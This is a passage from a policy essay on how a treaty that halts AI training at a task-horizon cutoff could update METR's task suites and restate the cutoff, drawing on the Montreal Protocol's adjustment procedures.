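A treaty would probably outlast several task suites, because any suite will need replacing once models solve nearly all of it. Kinniment and colleagues introduced their longer tasks only ten months after METR's previous revision. In an informal poll about how long horizons would be at the end of 2026, about a dozen METR staff put the chance at roughly 40% that METR would by then have stopped publishing a comparable number because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

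A change of tasks should begin with running the same models on both the old and new suites. For TH1.1, however, METR gave new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, because companies had withdrawn some of the others, some would have needed considerable changes to the agent software, and some had never been near the frontier. METR tested two models on the new tasks shortly before their developers withdrew them. An agreement should therefore require companies to keep old models available to the testing body.

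The parties then have to decide whether to change the cutoff for the new suite. If they chose 24 hours because they thought AI that could do a day of uninterrupted human work was dangerous, the number should stay the same. If they chose it because it lay a certain distance beyond existing AI, they should change the number so that it still corresponds to the same ability. The parties should record their reason in the treaty, because a government that wants a later halt will otherwise pick whichever reason gives the higher cutoff.

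Suppose they want to preserve the level of ability. The simplest method is to multiply the cutoff by the ratio of a model's new horizon to its old one. METR published old and new horizons for seven models when it introduced TH1.1, and they give very different answers for a 24-hour cutoff:

| Basis for the conversion | Restated cutoff |
|---|---|
| Average ratio for all seven models | 23 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 27 hours |
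| Average ratio for the five models from 2025 | 29 hours |
| GPT-5 alone | 37 hours |
| Trend line through all seven, extended to 24 hours | 55 hours |

The averages here are geometric means. The trend line gives the highest figure because the new suite widened the gap between weak and strong models, so extending the line beyond the strongest model tested predicts an even larger increase. But the extension runs from about five hours to 24, and Opus 4.5, the model nearest the cutoff, falls well below the line. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between 23 and 55 hours equals about four and a half months of further training.

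None of these methods is obviously wrong, so the parties should choose one before anyone sees the new results. The best choice is probably to use several models close to the cutoff, since very old models provide little evidence about that range. METR says the update showed how important it is to define which tasks a suite is meant to represent. If a treaty set rules for selecting tasks, successive suites would differ less and the restatement would matter less.

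#### How the ozone treaty changes its numbers

Someone has to approve the new suite and cutoff. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the compute thresholds after the agreement took effect. They would put the United States and China on an executive council and limit the number of parties needed for a modification, so that the parties could respond quickly. Finke would leave even more for later, with a new organisation specifying the conditions for relaxing the limits after a fixed period. Both designs avoid a slow renegotiation, but smaller states might object to limits they had no part in choosing.

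The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure for this problem. Its annexes list the chemicals and give each an "ozone-depleting potential", a factor that converts tonnes of the chemical into a common unit. The factor is 0.8 for CFC-113, a solvent, and 10 for halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers. Countries multiply their production and consumption of each chemical by its factor, and the limits apply to the totals. Human times in a task suite similarly put very different tasks on one scale.

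Article 2 of the protocol lets the parties adjust these factors and the timetable for reducing chemicals already listed without a new round of ratification. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. A proposed adjustment must reach all parties six months before the meeting that decides on it. If all efforts at consensus fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

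The parties have used this power to make large changes. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

Adding a new group of chemicals is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, and the amendment took effect in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

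A horizon treaty could divide changes in the same way. Adjustments could cover corrected human times, replacement tasks of the same kind and a cutoff restated by an agreed formula. The treaty could require an amendment to measure a new domain, such as biology, or to raise the cutoff to permit more capable AI. Instead of the double majority, it could require agreement from the United States, China and most other parties.

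The ozone timetable would be much too slow, however. It requires six months' notice before a decision and another six months before the decision takes effect. Horizons would grow tenfold in that year at the recent rate, and the process could take longer. Adjustments would also have more sudden consequences, since a revised horizon could require a company to stop a training run the same week, whereas chemical companies had years to switch to substitutes. The parties would have more reason to fight over each technical decision, so an expert panel would find it harder to stay out of politics.

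An outvoted state could also leave. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The task horizon doubles in slightly less than four months, so the other parties would have little time to respond.

The most important provision may be the one for when the parties cannot agree on a replacement suite. If the trigger lapsed when a suite became too easy, any government that opposed a halt could prevent one by rejecting every new suite. If training had to stop instead, that government would have a strong reason to accept a reasonable suite, though a government that wanted a halt could then cause one by refusing to agree. Since the treaty exists to stop training from passing a dangerous point, stopping is the better default. It could perhaps be combined with a short deadline, after which an independent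 panel would choose between the parties' final proposals.
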